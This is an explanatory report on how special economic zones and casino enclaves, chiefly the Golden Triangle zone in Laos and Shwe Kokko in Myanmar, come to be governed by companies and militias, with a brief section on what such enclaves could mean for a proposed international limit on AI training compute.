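# Special economic zones and casino enclaves as privately governed territory

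## What makes a special economic zone privately governed territory?

A special economic zone is an area where a state applies different rules on tax, customs, land or labour from those in the rest of the country, usually to attract investment. These zones go by many names, including free trade zone, export-processing zone and industrial park, and no single definition covers them all. Most have a marked boundary, a separate set of rules inside it, and some infrastructure for investors. *Global competition for investment prompts a surge in special economic zones*, a summary from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, reports nearly 5,400 zones across more than 145 economies in 2019, up from 4,000 zones five years earlier.

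An ordinary special economic zone is a factory park with a customs post. A private developer may own the buildings, collect the rent and maintain the roads, but it is only a landlord, because national police handle crime there and national courts hear disputes between tenants.

In a few zones, the landlord has become more like a government. It posts its own guards, issues permits, charges fees that work like taxes, supplies the electricity and decides who may enter. An enclave is a bounded area where someone other than the host state, the state whose territory it is, does most of the governing. Two of the main examples are the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone in Laos, which operates under a contract with the government, and Shwe Kokko in Myanmar, which depends on an armed group. UNCTAD's total includes zones of every kind, so it doesn't show how many are governed this way.

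### What a lease transfers

A lease gives a tenant the right to occupy and use land for a fixed period in return for rent. A concession is a broader contract in which a state gives a company long-term rights over land, sometimes with powers to run it, and usually with duties such as building roads or paying an annual fee. The term "concession holder" covers both the company and the person behind it. Terms can last for decades. Golden Boten City, a casino zone that opened in 2007 on the Lao side of the border with China, had a thirty-year lease on 16 square kilometres, with an option to renew twice.

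Neither contract transfers sovereignty, which is a state's supreme legal authority over its territory. In international law sovereignty belongs to states, so a company cannot acquire it by signing a lease. The company gets a right under the host state's own law, which the host's parliament can amend. The government can also cancel the contract, though it may then owe compensation. A state keeps sovereignty even when it leases land to another state and gives up nearly everything else. The 1903 agreement on Guantánamo Bay gives the United States complete jurisdiction and control over its naval base, far more authority than a casino concession gives a company, yet Cuba keeps ultimate sovereignty.

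### Title, delegated authority and de facto control

Sovereignty over a zone is a poor guide to who stops cars at its gate. Accounts of these zones often confuse legal title, delegated authority and de facto control.

Legal title determines whose territory the land is, and an enclave remains the host state's territory however little that state does there. Delegated authority is governing power that the host state has granted by law or contract and can in principle take back. For example, a decree may let a zone committee allot plots or collect a fee. De facto control is power that someone exercises in practice, whether or not the law grants it.

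Legal authority and de facto control often differ. One company may have legal authority to run a security office but leave the patrols to national officers, while another may have no authority over policing but employ the only armed men in the area. An official who ignores de facto control has tolerated it but has not delegated authority, because there is no document for a later government to revoke or a court to read.

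The difference between delegated authority and de facto control matters most to anyone who wants to close an enclave. A government can end delegated authority by repealing the decree or cancelling the concession, but de facto control ends only when its holder loses the guards, money or supplies that sustain it. Where an armed group backs the developer, as at Shwe Kokko, cancelling a permit may change nothing by itself. Most enclaves combine both, so it makes more sense to ask who has each power of government than to ask who governs the enclave as a whole.

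### Six powers to compare

| Power | What its holder decides | Signs that it is in private hands |
|---|---|---|
| Land allocation | Who may build, farm or live on which plot, and who has to move | The company grants plots and relocates villagers itself |
| Policing | Who patrols, arrests and detains | Company guards or militiamen patrol, and national police need permission to enter |
| Entry and exit | Who may cross the boundary, and with what papers | The company runs the gate, or workers cannot leave |
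| Taxes and fees | Who collects money from residents and businesses, and who keeps it | The company collects and pays the state a fixed sum |
| Utilities | Who supplies electricity, water, phones and internet | The company supplies them, sometimes from across a border |
| Courts | Who settles disputes and punishes | Managers impose fines, and residents cannot in practice reach a national judge |

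Golden Boten City shows how these powers can be divided among different holders. The land remained Lao, but the company paid the state a fixed annual fee, $700,000 in the early years, and in return could levy its own taxes. About 700 company guards policed the zone in uniforms resembling those of the Chinese police, and the phone lines came from China. The Lao border post at first stood behind the zone, so gamblers from China could reach the casinos without passing through Lao immigration. Within a few years of the opening, Laos partly regained control of the border and policing. It moved the border post so that casino visitors had to pass through it, and in 2010 it put a unit of its own police into the zone.

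The six functions are not equally important. Whoever controls policing and entry can keep out inspectors, journalists and rescuers, and can keep workers in. Control of utilities can be less complete than it looks, because a company may own every cable inside its fence but buy its electricity from a neighbouring country, whose government can cut it off. The judicial function is easy to miss because enclaves rarely open courthouses, but a manager who fines people and holds them until they pay has taken over part of a judge's work.

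### Graduated sovereignty

Scholars who study such arrangements often start from what the anthropologist Aihwa Ong calls graduated sovereignty in *Globalization and New Strategies of Ruling in Developing Countries*. Ong argued that governments in Southeast Asia's industrialising economies had begun to treat people and places differently according to their use to the world market, rather than simply dissolving under globalisation. Malaysia groomed a favoured group of Malays for business with education, tax breaks and bailouts. Semi-official corporate agencies ran its free trade zones, where most of the workers were young women under strict discipline. Forest peoples who resisted settlement got very little protection against logging companies. Ong also describes "growth triangles" that straddle borders, the largest of which combined Singaporean managers, Malaysian technical staff and cheap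 Indonesian labour in one production network. Quasi-governmental agencies administer these triangles and take over local functions of the state "without challenging its formal sovereignty". A state's role can therefore range from very strong in one district to almost irrelevant in another.

Ong's account describes delegated authority well but fits an armed enclave less well. The governments Ong had in mind mostly chose how much control to exercise in different areas, whereas Myanmar's central government has never governed much in parts of the country's borderlands.

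Poverty also limits a state's choice over zones. Greg Raymond, a defence scholar at the Australian National University who surveyed the region's transport links and zones, notes that in 2019 average output per head in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam was a tenth of that in the other six members of ASEAN, the regional bloc. The remote interior had never had much infrastructure. In the nineteenth century, it was quicker to sail from Saigon to Paris than to travel overland from Saigon to Luang Prabang in Laos. A company that offers to build a town on such land offers something the government could not afford. Raymond concludes that weak governance makes Laos and Myanmar both keen on zones and vulnerable to losing sovereignty, whereas Thailand and Vietnam have kept more freedom to bargain.

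He also describes the zones as nodes of control that extend China's influence. That seems right for industrial parks with Chinese state backing but doubtful for the casino towns. Boten adopted the Chinese state's slogans, currency and the look of its police, yet Chinese authorities have repeatedly tried to stop the casino trade just outside China's borders.

### Why casinos gather at borders

Gambling is illegal in mainland China apart from the state lotteries. Macau, which has its own laws, is the only Chinese territory with legal casinos. That leaves many would-be gamblers with no legal casino nearby. Yunnan, in China's far southwest, has a border of 4,060 kilometres with Myanmar, Laos and Vietnam. A casino just across that border is a short trip for its customers and outside the jurisdiction of the Chinese police. The operator needs land there and a government or militia willing to lease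 it.

Mong La, a town in Myanmar's Shan State ruled by a former communist militia, was an early model. Its leaders authorised casinos in 1998, and Chinese visitors came in large numbers. In 2003 China closed the crossing to Chinese citizens from outside the area because it was concerned that its officials were gambling there. Casinos then moved elsewhere in the militia's territory and beyond it. Two men who had run gambling halls in Mong La later took land in Laos, where one headed Golden Boten City and the other obtained the Golden Triangle concession.

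Neither the Golden Triangle zone nor Shwe Kokko borders China. Both face Thailand across a river. Thailand has also long banned casinos, which helps explain their location, since it gives them a second market nearby. Thai roads and airports can also bring customers from further away. Distance from China has another advantage for the operator. Boten depended on a single Chinese border crossing, where Chinese officials could put pressure on it, while a town opposite Thailand depends on the decisions of a different government.

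Online gambling then let staff in an enclave take bets from players who never left home, so operators no longer needed to be near their customers. Some of the same enclaves later housed scam compounds, guarded sites from which operators run online fraud, often with forced labour. Both kinds of operation need electricity, a data connection, and guards whom no outside police force overrules.

### Data centres and an AI prohibition

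A data centre needs the first two of those things on a much larger scale. It is one or more buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to run them continuously. AI developers use data centres for training, in which a program processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts itself until its outputs improve. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP (a one followed by fifteen zeros) every second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days of continuous use.

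An AI prohibition would be an international agreement that bans training AI systems above a stated level. Draft texts exist, and compute is an obvious way to define that level, because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they run, before anyone knows what the finished system can do. Enclaves complicate such an agreement because it would bind states, and the state that signed may not control entry to the enclave.

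As of December 2026, no AI prohibition is in force, and the governments discussing AI are mostly discussing milder measures. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The compact is about keeping AI under human control. It is still a non-binding proposal and does not aim to halt development, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A week earlier, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to work out a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

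The United States and China would matter most to any ban. On 20 November President Trump announced that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that no details followed. Before they met, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If that became an enforced rule, it would close foreign enclaves to those companies even without a treaty.

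American lawmakers unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Even if Congress passed it, this national statute could reach a data centre in Laos or Myanmar only through the American people, companies or equipment involved.

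## What did Laos hand over in the Golden Triangle zone, and what did it keep?

The Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone is in Bokeo province in northwest Laos, where the Mekong separates the country from Thailand and Myanmar. In 2007 the Lao government granted a concession there to the Kings Romans Group, a company registered in Hong Kong and also known by the Lao name Dok Ngiew Kham, or Golden Kapok. Its chairman, Zhao Wei, is a former timber trader from northeast China who had run casinos in Macau and Myanmar. The company was running casinos in the area by 2009, and in February 2010 the government formally made it a special economic zone. Zhao became chairman of the zone as well as of the company.

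### The 2007 deal

Published accounts differ on how long the lease runs. Company documents from 2010 put it at ninety-nine years, as does *Contested Borderlands* (Luzzu 2024), an ethnographic study based on fieldwork in the zone between 2014 and 2018. News reports from 2010 that cited the government gave seventy-five. *Negotiating post-resettlement livelihoods* (Laungaramsri and Sengchanh 2018), a study of a village that the company moved, describes a seventy-five-year contract that can be extended to ninety-nine. This version is the best supported because it accounts for both numbers. *Bokeo International Airport opens as new gateway to the Golden Triangle* (2026), an article in the Thai newspaper The Nation, gives fifty-five years. One guess is that the newspaper counted the years remaining, since a seventy-five-year term that began in 2007 would have had fifty-six left in 2026.

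The three figures for the area (827, about 3,000 and about 10,000 hectares) are consistent because each smaller area is part of the next. Laungaramsri and Sengchanh identify 827 hectares as the land the company developed in the first period and 3,000 hectares as the whole project. Luzzu gives a total of 100 square kilometres, or 10,000 hectares, and assigns 30 per cent of it, or 3,000 hectares, to development and the rest to conservation. The company therefore seems to hold about 10,000 hectares, most of it forested hills, and to be able to build on about 3,000.

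In 2010 a zone manager put the first year's fee at about $850,000, and Luzzu gives the same sum. That is $85 a hectare across the zone's 10,000 hectares, or a little over $280 a hectare counting only buildable land. Boten's company paid about $440 a hectare in its early years. The rent was small, and Laos mainly wanted investment. According to Laungaramsri and Sengchanh, the company promised a total of $2 billion, including $87 million for the first period, and the state took a 20 per cent share in the venture.

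It is unclear how much of that money arrived. In late 2010 Zhao claimed to have invested more than $500 million, but the provincial planning department had registered only $26 million by mid-2009. Luzzu cites a government figure of about $1 billion by 2016. The 20 per cent share also makes Laos a part-owner of a business it is supposed to regulate, so the government would lose money as a shareholder if it closed the casino.

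### Decree 443/PM and its replacement

Laos's 2009 investment law provided for special economic zones, and on 26 October 2010 the prime minister issued Decree 443/PM on how to run them. The Golden Triangle already had its own decree, No. 090/PM, which JBIC, a Japanese state bank, dates to 4 February 2010. A national committee made up almost entirely of senior officials was to oversee all the zones. According to VDSC (2011), a Vietnamese brokerage that republishes regional news, the committee could waive fuel tariffs for developers in remote areas and set their land fees below a national ceiling.

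Somsavat Lengsavad, then a deputy prime minister, presented the decree at a workshop in Vientiane as a way to limit activities in the zones. He also said that new zones could not open casinos, according to VDSC's *No casino in new special economic zones* (2010). Gambling is illegal in Laos, but the Golden Triangle zone had an exception.

The decree was more favorable to developers than his remarks suggested. It divided the management of a zone between an Administrative Committee and an Economic Committee. Around 2011, a Lao police official chaired the Golden Triangle's Administrative Committee, with a member of the National Assembly as vice-chairman, and Zhao chaired the Economic Committee. Accounts differ on who else sat on the Economic Committee. At Boten, which seems to have had the same statutes, the investors appointed all its members. Diana, an anthropologist who did fieldwork in the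 Golden Triangle in 2010 and 2015, describes in *Liquid Labourscape* (2017) two joint boards, each with Lao officials and company representatives, under the final supervision of the national government.

Article 94 delegated the larger job to the Economic Committee, not the state's committee. The Economic Committee was responsible for "security and order", education, public health, cultural development and the allocation of land. The Lao police kept a role under Articles 58 and 59, and were to deal with problems that the company couldn't settle. Under Articles 87 and 88, the surrounding district and villages were to train residents for work and protect the zone's facilities. The decree had no rules for protecting residents and employees or for settling disputes.

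On paper, Laos later took much of that authority back. Decree 188 of 7 June 2018 replaced Decree 443, according to Lao Trade Portal, a government website. According to JCLao's *New Decree Offers Tax Breaks For Investors in Lao SEZs*, one complaint about the old decree was that some zones had issued their own rules that conflicted with it.

Laos's *Decree on Special Economic Zone* (2018) put the zones under an authority that belongs to the Ministry of Planning and Investment, and the minister appoints its director. The authority registers businesses, issues construction permits, manages labour and helps collect revenue for the state budget. Setting up a zone's own security unit requires a proposal to the minister of public security.

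The 2018 change is the closest thing to a test of whether repealing a decree can end private government in an enclave, and there is little evidence that it worked. The official notice lists Decree 443 and a 2015 decision as replaced, but not the Golden Triangle's own Decree 090. Lao SEZ's *Legal Documents and Others*, the government's catalogue of zone law, lists Decree 090 alongside the newer decrees. The concession contract is also separate from any decree. More importantly, reports from inside the zone after 2018 describe police who still could not come and go freely.

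### Land, money and utilities

Luzzu found that the company could sublease plots, transfer land rights, set the prices and review applications from businesses. By 2016, 59 firms were operating under it. Laos still issued enterprise licences and approved large construction projects, so a firm needed the consent of both the company and the state. Under the 2018 rules, as JCLao describes them, people who own property in a zone must hand it to the government when the concession ends.

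The company paid the salaries, bonuses and pension allowances of the Lao officials who worked there, and adjusted them to the zone's economic performance. Luzzu traces this to Article 55 of Decree 443, so the arrangement was not secret. It was a cheap way for a poor province to staff an office, but an official whose bonus depends on the zone's takings has a reason not to scrutinize the casino closely.

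Diana also heard rumours that senior Lao figures kept Zhao in check by asking for payment before they let his projects advance. If the rumours are true, the company needed their approval. She found that there was constant friction between the Lao and Chinese sides over decisions, and that some Lao officials obstructed the company's plans.

It is less clear who collected taxes. The company running the Boten zone levied its own taxes, and the Golden Triangle zone's matching statutes suggest that its company could do the same. Luzzu, however, counts tax collection among the functions that the state kept, alongside the tax breaks and customs exemptions it granted to investors. Both accounts could be true if the company collected local charges while the state taxed businesses under national law. How the two sides divided the revenue is uncertain.

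Laos supplied few of the utilities. In 2010 and 2011 the electricity came from Thailand, and Thai and Chinese companies provided the telephone networks. The company built the roads, the water supply and the waste disposal. The clocks ran on Beijing time, and most people paid in yuan. VietnamPlus' *Laos intensifies management of SEZs* reports that Vilay Lakhamfong, deputy prime minister and minister of public security, told the zone's managers on a visit to use the Lao kip for all purchases. The need for this instruction shows that Lao monetary law had little daily effect there.

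### Guards and police

In 2010 and 2011 the zone had a Safety Office with about a hundred Lao policemen and, under separate command, a detachment of Chinese and Burmese guards. The Lao officers patrolled the countryside in new cars but were not seen around the casinos. A few years later Luzzu found that company guards kept order, handled minor disputes and referred those they couldn't resolve to the Lao police. Lao soldiers also patrolled.

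Later reports describe the police as having much less authority. In November 2022 Radio Free Asia's *Lao authorities seem powerless to stop crime in Golden Triangle economic zone* reported that Lao police needed permission from casino officials to enter. A police official in Bokeo confirmed that workers in trouble had to call the zone's own units. The conflict-research organisation Crisis Group visited in 2023, and its *Stepping into South East Asia's Most Conspicuous Criminal Enclave* (2024) also mentions the permission rule, as something its team had heard. It describes a private force called the "public security bureau", after the Chinese police units of that name. Neither report cites a written rule. If there was none, the company had de facto control, which the 2018 decree could not remove.

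Yet Lao police did work inside the zone. Luzzu describes their raids on the Burmese Village, a settlement of shacks on the zone's edge where about 40,000 migrant workers lived. One resident said officers had arrested about 250 people that day for not having papers. To get out, each needed a guarantor and $90, up from $30 a few years earlier.

The reports are consistent because police access varied within the zone. Police could arrest undocumented labourers at the edges of the zone, but they stayed away from the casinos and paid less attention to the company's dormitories. By 2022 they could not freely enter the offices where employers ran online fraud. A worker told Radio Free Asia that the police could not fine or arrest the people behind the call centres. Crisis Group's team saw four guarded towers with barred windows and razor wire, and locals said that people were locked inside and forced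 to work as scammers. But in 2024 Lao police raided the zone with Chinese officers.

### Borders and disputes

Laos kept much more control over the border than over the casino district, and that control grew. A Burmese worker who arrived in 2010 told Luzzu that crossing was easy at first and that officials checked only Chinese passports. By 2018 there was an international crossing with strict rules, and officials in Vientiane issued the working visas. Lao and Chinese employees handled the papers together behind the counters. Company staff in casino uniforms carried stacks of passports from desk to desk, each passport with a 100-yuan note inside to speed things up.

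Casino customers faced few border checks. They received a ten-day pass, and a company office on the Thai side held their passports while they played. The most valued guests drove past the checks altogether. Burmese workers had to apply in person for a six-month permit, while other nationalities could get a year. The fee for Burmese workers rose eightfold, from $19 to $152 a year, charged as $76 every six months. The permits gave the Lao state revenue and a record of who was there, and gave the company a legal workforce that depended on its employers for the right to stay.

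Access for outsiders is divided in the same way. The zone's Lao vice-chairman welcomed Luzzu's research, but Luzzu also needed Zhao's explicit permission to interview workers and enter casino buildings.

The company handled most disputes. One of Luzzu's cases concerns a Ukrainian casino worker who crashed her motorbike after drinking and left her Chinese passenger in a coma. The company took her passport and salary card so that she couldn't leave. It later gave the passport to the Lao police, who held it until she could reach a private settlement with the passenger's family. The case never went through ordinary legal channels, and the police guaranteed a settlement that the company had arranged.

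Provincial officials have tried to regain oversight of employment disputes. In February 2022, Bokeo's committee for the zone required every worker to have a signed contract bearing the committee's seal, for use in any dispute with an employer, according to The Laotian Times. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lao officials propose new labor contract to protect workers in Chinese-run SEZ* (2022) reports that labour officials and former workers doubted this would stop abuse, because Lao authorities had so little power there.

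### The airport and the port

After 2018, the government gave Zhao's companies more to run. Bokeo International Airport, which officially opened on 6 March 2026, is Laos's first airport under a build-operate-transfer contract, in which a company pays for a facility, runs it for a fixed term and then hands it to the state. A Hong Kong affiliate of Dok Ngiew Kham holds the fifty-year contract and put up all the money, more than 6 billion baht according to The Nation. The newspaper places the airport inside the zone, while Crisis Group puts it five kilometres away.

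The terminal can handle two million passengers a year, but it opened with one flight a day, to Vientiane. The company plans routes to Bangkok, Hanoi, Hong Kong, Kunming and Guangzhou. If those start, Chinese visitors will no longer need to travel through northern Thailand, where Thai officials can now stop them.

Somsavat, long out of office, attended the ceremony, and The Nation describes him as a close associate of Zhao. Zhao did not attend. Reports said he was 74 and receiving medical treatment in Vientiane. The zone's contracts belong to companies and would outlast him, but his personal ties to Lao leaders might not, and it is unclear how much of the zone's autonomy depends on those ties.

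The port is further behind. Zhao and a deputy prime minister broke ground at Ban Mom, on the Mekong, on 3 October 2020. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Casino Kingpin Behind New Mekong Port to Serve Golden Triangle SEZ* reported that another of his affiliates had taken over from a failed venture by Vietnamese, Lao and Thai firms and would spend $50 million over nine years. More than three years later, Crisis Group still described the port, on a 2,000-hectare site, as at the planning stage. It would handle all the zone's river cargo.

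Thailand already has a large port 15 kilometres downstream. Brian Eyler of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, saw little sense in another for regional trade, and guessed that the new port would mostly serve Chinese commerce, "legal and illicit".

### What residents gained and lost

According to Crisis Group, Bokeo went from one of the poorest provinces in Laos to one of the best off after the zone opened, and since 2013 poverty has fallen faster there than in any other province. The zone probably deserves some of the credit, since a town of about 100,000 people buys food, land and labour. But the province also got a new road linking Thailand to China, and a provincial average can't show whether the people who lost their fields also gained.

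Few of the casino jobs went to local people. Laungaramsri and Sengchanh counted 25 villagers from the resettled community who got work as card dealers in 2012, all aged 15 to 25, and 20 in 2017. They earned $180 to $250 a month, which was decent by local standards, but the shifts were long and the rooms full of smoke, and many soon left. Most of the zone's workers were Chinese or Burmese. Pay for the same work varied by nationality. In Luzzu's interviews, a Chinese dealer earned about $480 a month and a Lao dealer $260.

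The resettled village, Ban Khuan, had 130 households. Its people were lowland rice growers with secure paddy fields and trade across the river, not the destitute farmers described in the company's publicity. They sent representatives to Vientiane to petition against the move, but the government replied that it had already approved the project. District officials then pressed the villagers to accept, and told them wrongly that the new site was only a few hundred metres away and that they could still use their old gardens. The dispute lasted about four years, and the villagers moved into their new houses around January 2012.

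Compensation depended on what each family owned. Well-off households received roughly $26,000 to $34,000, and one landlord about $170,000. Small landholders got $1,500 at most, and landless families got a house and no cash. The houses' walls cracked and their roofs leaked in the first rainy season. Twenty families grew organic vegetables under contract, but the company did not buy the harvest. The company supplied fifty motorised rickshaws for carrying tourists. Villagers bought four, because most visitors used the company's free transport.

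About half of the village's former paddy land then lay unused, and by 2017 some eighty households were planting rice and maize on it again. They pay no rent and have no written agreement, so the company can take the land back whenever it wants. Laungaramsri and Sengchanh see this as a safety valve that lets the company contain people its casino has no work for. About thirteen households did well, including that of the former village head, who had sided with the company and received a salaried casino job with no duties.

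People in neighbouring Ban Si Boon Hueang protested in their fields and rejected the terms that Ban Khuan had accepted, and the company agreed to leave their village where it was. They gave up some of their paddies but held out for a market price. Diana reports that protests in 2014 halted the airport plan, even though the army cracked down on the demonstrators. Construction began six years later.

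Other residents found new ways to earn a living. Luzzu met a woman who refused to sell her land to Chinese investors, learned Chinese and opened a food business. Diana met another who had lost her farmland and now ran a busy noodle stall opposite the casino. These successes went to people who had some land, savings or a marketable skill, so they are weak evidence of how people with none of these fared.

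At Ban Mom, the provincial governor set the price of the port's land at about $16,000 for 16 hectares that the village regarded as protected forest. The villagers asked for three times as much. Decree 443 had given power over land to the company's committee, but here a public official held it again and used it to set the terms of a private purchase.

### Who is sovereign there?

Scholars of the zone agree on most of these facts but disagree about how to interpret them. The anthropologist Pál Nyíri, who visited in 2010 and 2011, argues that much of the sovereignty has passed to a private corporation. The company uses Chinese-style slogans, notices and uniforms to look like a state and so make its rule seem legitimate.

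Laungaramsri (2015), in *Commodifying Sovereignty*, argues instead that Laos offers its sovereign rights for sale to attract investors. This creates a "self-imposed extraterritoriality", in which a state chooses to exempt foreigners from its ordinary law. Laungaramsri and Sengchanh call Laos a "broker state" that acquires land and persuades villagers on behalf of private capital. Luzzu thinks both accounts make Laos too passive, and argues that the government uses the company's money to build roads, register people and police a borderland it had never governed closely.

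These accounts predict different things about each power. If the company governs, its decisions should stand without the state. If Laos is selling, its officials should act as the buyer's agents. If Laos is building its own power, its presence should grow over time, including where that inconveniences the company.

| Power | Position before the 2024 raids | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Land allocation | The company sublet plots, and officials helped it to obtain them | Sale by the state |
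| Policing | The company controlled the core, and Lao police raided the margins | Company government in the core |
| Entry and exit | Laos issued visas and permits, with company staff at the counters | State-building |
| Taxes and fees | Laos earned money from permits, and the company paid officials | Sale, with much still uncertain |
| Utilities | The company built them, and the power came from Thailand | Company government |
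| Courts | The company arranged settlements, and police backed them | Company government |

Luzzu is more convincing on borders. The Lao state did more there in 2018 than in 2010, and it was not simply carrying out the company's orders. But Luzzu's two main cases are border control and Burmese workers' papers, where the state was strongest. New permits cost the workers money and gave the company a more settled labour force, so the state's growing role suited the company. Luzzu's research also ended in 2018, and the accounts of police having to ask before entering the zone came later.

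The idea of a sale fits the land best. District officials misled their own citizens to help a company obtain a village, in effect acting as brokers. The idea fits the zone as a whole less well, because a buyer normally keeps what it has bought, whereas Laos rewrote the terms in 2018 and its officials could delay Zhao's projects when they chose. Laos also charged little for such a large grant, which suggests that it was exchanging land and authority for development more than selling them for revenue.

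Nyíri's account describes daily life around the casino better than either of the others. Diana objects that sharing sovereignty is an old habit in the upper Mekong, so an arrangement that looks like a loss to outsiders may look normal to a Lao official. She sees the zone as an experiment that Laos runs haphazardly, under authoritarian rule, to raise revenue and renew its hold on the territory. Her objection bears on whether Laos lost something it had held before, but not on the narrower claim that the company decided most of what happened in the zone's core. Luzzu comes close to conceding that narrower claim, and finds Nyíri's idea of sovereignty shared with a corporation more suitable than Ong's later description of special economic zones as "neoliberal enclaves", where market mechanisms begin to replace state authority.

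Cases where Laos and the company wanted different things would show more about who controls the zone than the decrees can, but few are on record. In January 2018 a deputy prime minister gave Zhao a development prize, days before the United States imposed sanctions on him. In October 2022 the government awarded him a medal for his contribution to national defence and public security in the zone. Both times, Lao leaders were endorsing the man who held the powers they had handed over, so the zone's independence had not yet been tested against their will. The clearest intervention before 2024 came in 2015, when Chinese authorities and Lao officials together shut down one of the zone's online casinos after its scams had hurt Chinese citizens.

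## Who governs Shwe Kokko?

Shwe Kokko lies in Myanmar's Karen State (officially Kayin State), on the Moei River opposite Thailand, about 16 kilometres north of the trading town of Myawaddy. A Karen militia holds the land, and a company founded by the Chinese-born businessman She Zhijiang developed the town. Myanmar's army, which commanded the militia from 2010, has mostly let both operate. Unlike the Golden Triangle zone, which began with a government contract, Shwe Kokko has its origins in a war.

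### How a militia came to hold the land

The Karen National Union (KNU), which has fought the central government for decades, set up a trading post called Kawmoorah on this stretch of river in 1968. It became an important source of tax revenue for the KNU, according to *Gambling Away Our Lands* (2020), a study by the Karen Peace Support Network, a coalition of Karen civil society groups. After an army attack in 1977, the KNU moved the base into a loop of the river with Thailand on three sides. The army could then attack by land from only one direction, where the KNU built concrete bunkers and razor-wire barricades. Repeated assaults in 1989 and 1990 failed.

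Government troops captured the Kawmoorah base in February 1995 with help from the Democratic Karen Buddhist Army, which a group of Karen soldiers had just formed after breaking away from the KNU. One of its commanders, Saw Chit Thu, had served in the KNU battalion that held the base. Burmese media later reported that about 600 government soldiers had died trying to capture it.

The militia's hold on the land began when the army rewarded Chit Thu's men with a share of control over the border trade, including logging. They set up a sawmill north of the old base, and the families, workers and traders who settled around it formed the village of Shwe Kokko. Many of the area's earlier inhabitants were by then in refugee camps across the river. In January 1997 the breakaway force crossed into Thailand and burned two of those camps, leaving about 10,000 people homeless.

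In 2010 the army turned the breakaway force into the Karen Border Guard Force, with 13 battalions. By regulation, each battalion includes 30 regular army officers, one of whom is deputy commander. Chit Thu became a colonel in 2014, and the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, pinned on his badge. The new status let the militia's commanders expand their businesses. The Nation's *From rebel to kingpin* describes how Chit Thu took control of northern Myawaddy while another officer, Saw Mote Thone, took the south. Before the pandemic, the militia's 27 unofficial river crossings handled up to $1.5 billion in goods a year.

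### The partnership with Yatai

She Zhijiang grew up in Hunan province and made his money in online gambling in the Philippines. He has used several names and became a Cambodian citizen in 2017. According to *The Karen Border Guard Force/Karen National Army criminal business network exposed* (2024), an investigation by the campaign group Justice For Myanmar, he and Chit Thu signed a first agreement in December 2016. In February 2017 they set up a joint company, Myanmar Yatai.

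In The Irrawaddy's *BGF Plans Large City Expansion Project in Karen State* (2017), Saw Min Min Oo, who manages the militia's businesses, said that Yatai would put up all the capital and the militia would provide between 1,000 and 2,000 acres. According to Naw Betty Han's *Shwe Kokko*, a 2019 report for Frontier Myanmar, the official register lists the militia as holding 20 per cent of Myanmar Yatai, a Cambodian shareholder (evidently She) about 68 per cent, and Malaysian investors about 12 per cent.

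Some reports also describe a 30/70 split of the profits, presumably with the smaller part going to the militia. Both figures could be right, since partners can divide profits differently from shares, but the 30/70 split is harder to check than an entry in a state register. Tower and Clapp (2020), in *Myanmar's Casino Cities*, a report for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), describe similar bargains across Karen State, in which armed groups provide land and receive a share of the profits.

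At Shwe Kokko, the militia holds a 20 per cent share in Min Min Oo's name, the same share that the Lao state holds in the Golden Triangle.

She Zhijiang presented the project as part of China's Belt and Road Initiative, the Chinese government's overseas infrastructure programme, and many people believed him. Early reports confused his company with Jilin Yatai, an unrelated Chinese firm with a similar name. Cheng, in *Shwe Kokko Special Economic Zone / Yatai New City*, an overview last updated in 2022, reports that a 2019 bill in the United States Senate repeated the mistake. It described a Chinese plan to settle 320,000 people in Karen territory, although the final act left the clause out. A Chinese diplomat had attended a signing ceremony for the project in 2017, and a subsidiary of a large Chinese state-owned company had signed a construction contract. But in August 2020 the Chinese embassy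 said that the project was a third-country investment and had nothing to do with the Belt and Road.

### What Myanmar approved and what Yatai built

Yatai had very little official permission. In 2017 the chief minister of Karen State, Nan Khin Htwe Myint, told The Irrawaddy that her government had allowed the militia to begin on 60 acres. State governments could approve investments of only up to $5 million, so anything larger needed national approval. Frontier Myanmar's *MIC approves Border Guard Force-backed luxury villas project* (2018) reported that in July 2018 the Myanmar Investment Commission approved high-end villas on 25.5 acres at a cost of $22.5 million. A commission official said the commission knew nothing about any later phases.

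| | Area | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Villas that the commission approved in 2018 | 10.3 hectares (25.5 acres) | $22.5 million |
| Whole project as the militia described it in 2018 | About 810 hectares (2,000 acres) | Not given |
| Whole project in Yatai's published rules | About 12,000 hectares | $15 billion |
| Town on satellite images in early 2026 | 800 to 900 hectares | Unknown |

Published figures for the full plan's area vary widely, probably in part because of confusion between mu and acres. A mu is a Chinese unit equal to a fifteenth of a hectare, or about a sixth of an acre. A Yatai booklet quoted by the Karen Peace Support Network has 180,000 mu, while the planning proposal that the militia gave Naw Betty Han has 180,000 acres. The first phase is 1,300 mu in the booklet and 525 hectares, or about 1,300 acres, in the proposal.

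*Shwe Kokko* (2026), a study by Myanmar Witness, a group that checks footage and images from Myanmar, measured the town by satellite. In early 2026 the town was about eighty times the size of the area the commission had approved, but only about 7 per cent of the area in Yatai's booklet. It was close to the 2,000 acres the militia had mentioned in 2018, and the $15 billion city was mostly advertising. Cheng estimates construction by 2022 at about $500 million, but Yatai's booklet had already claimed that sum in early 2019, so the estimate may not be independent of the company's claim.

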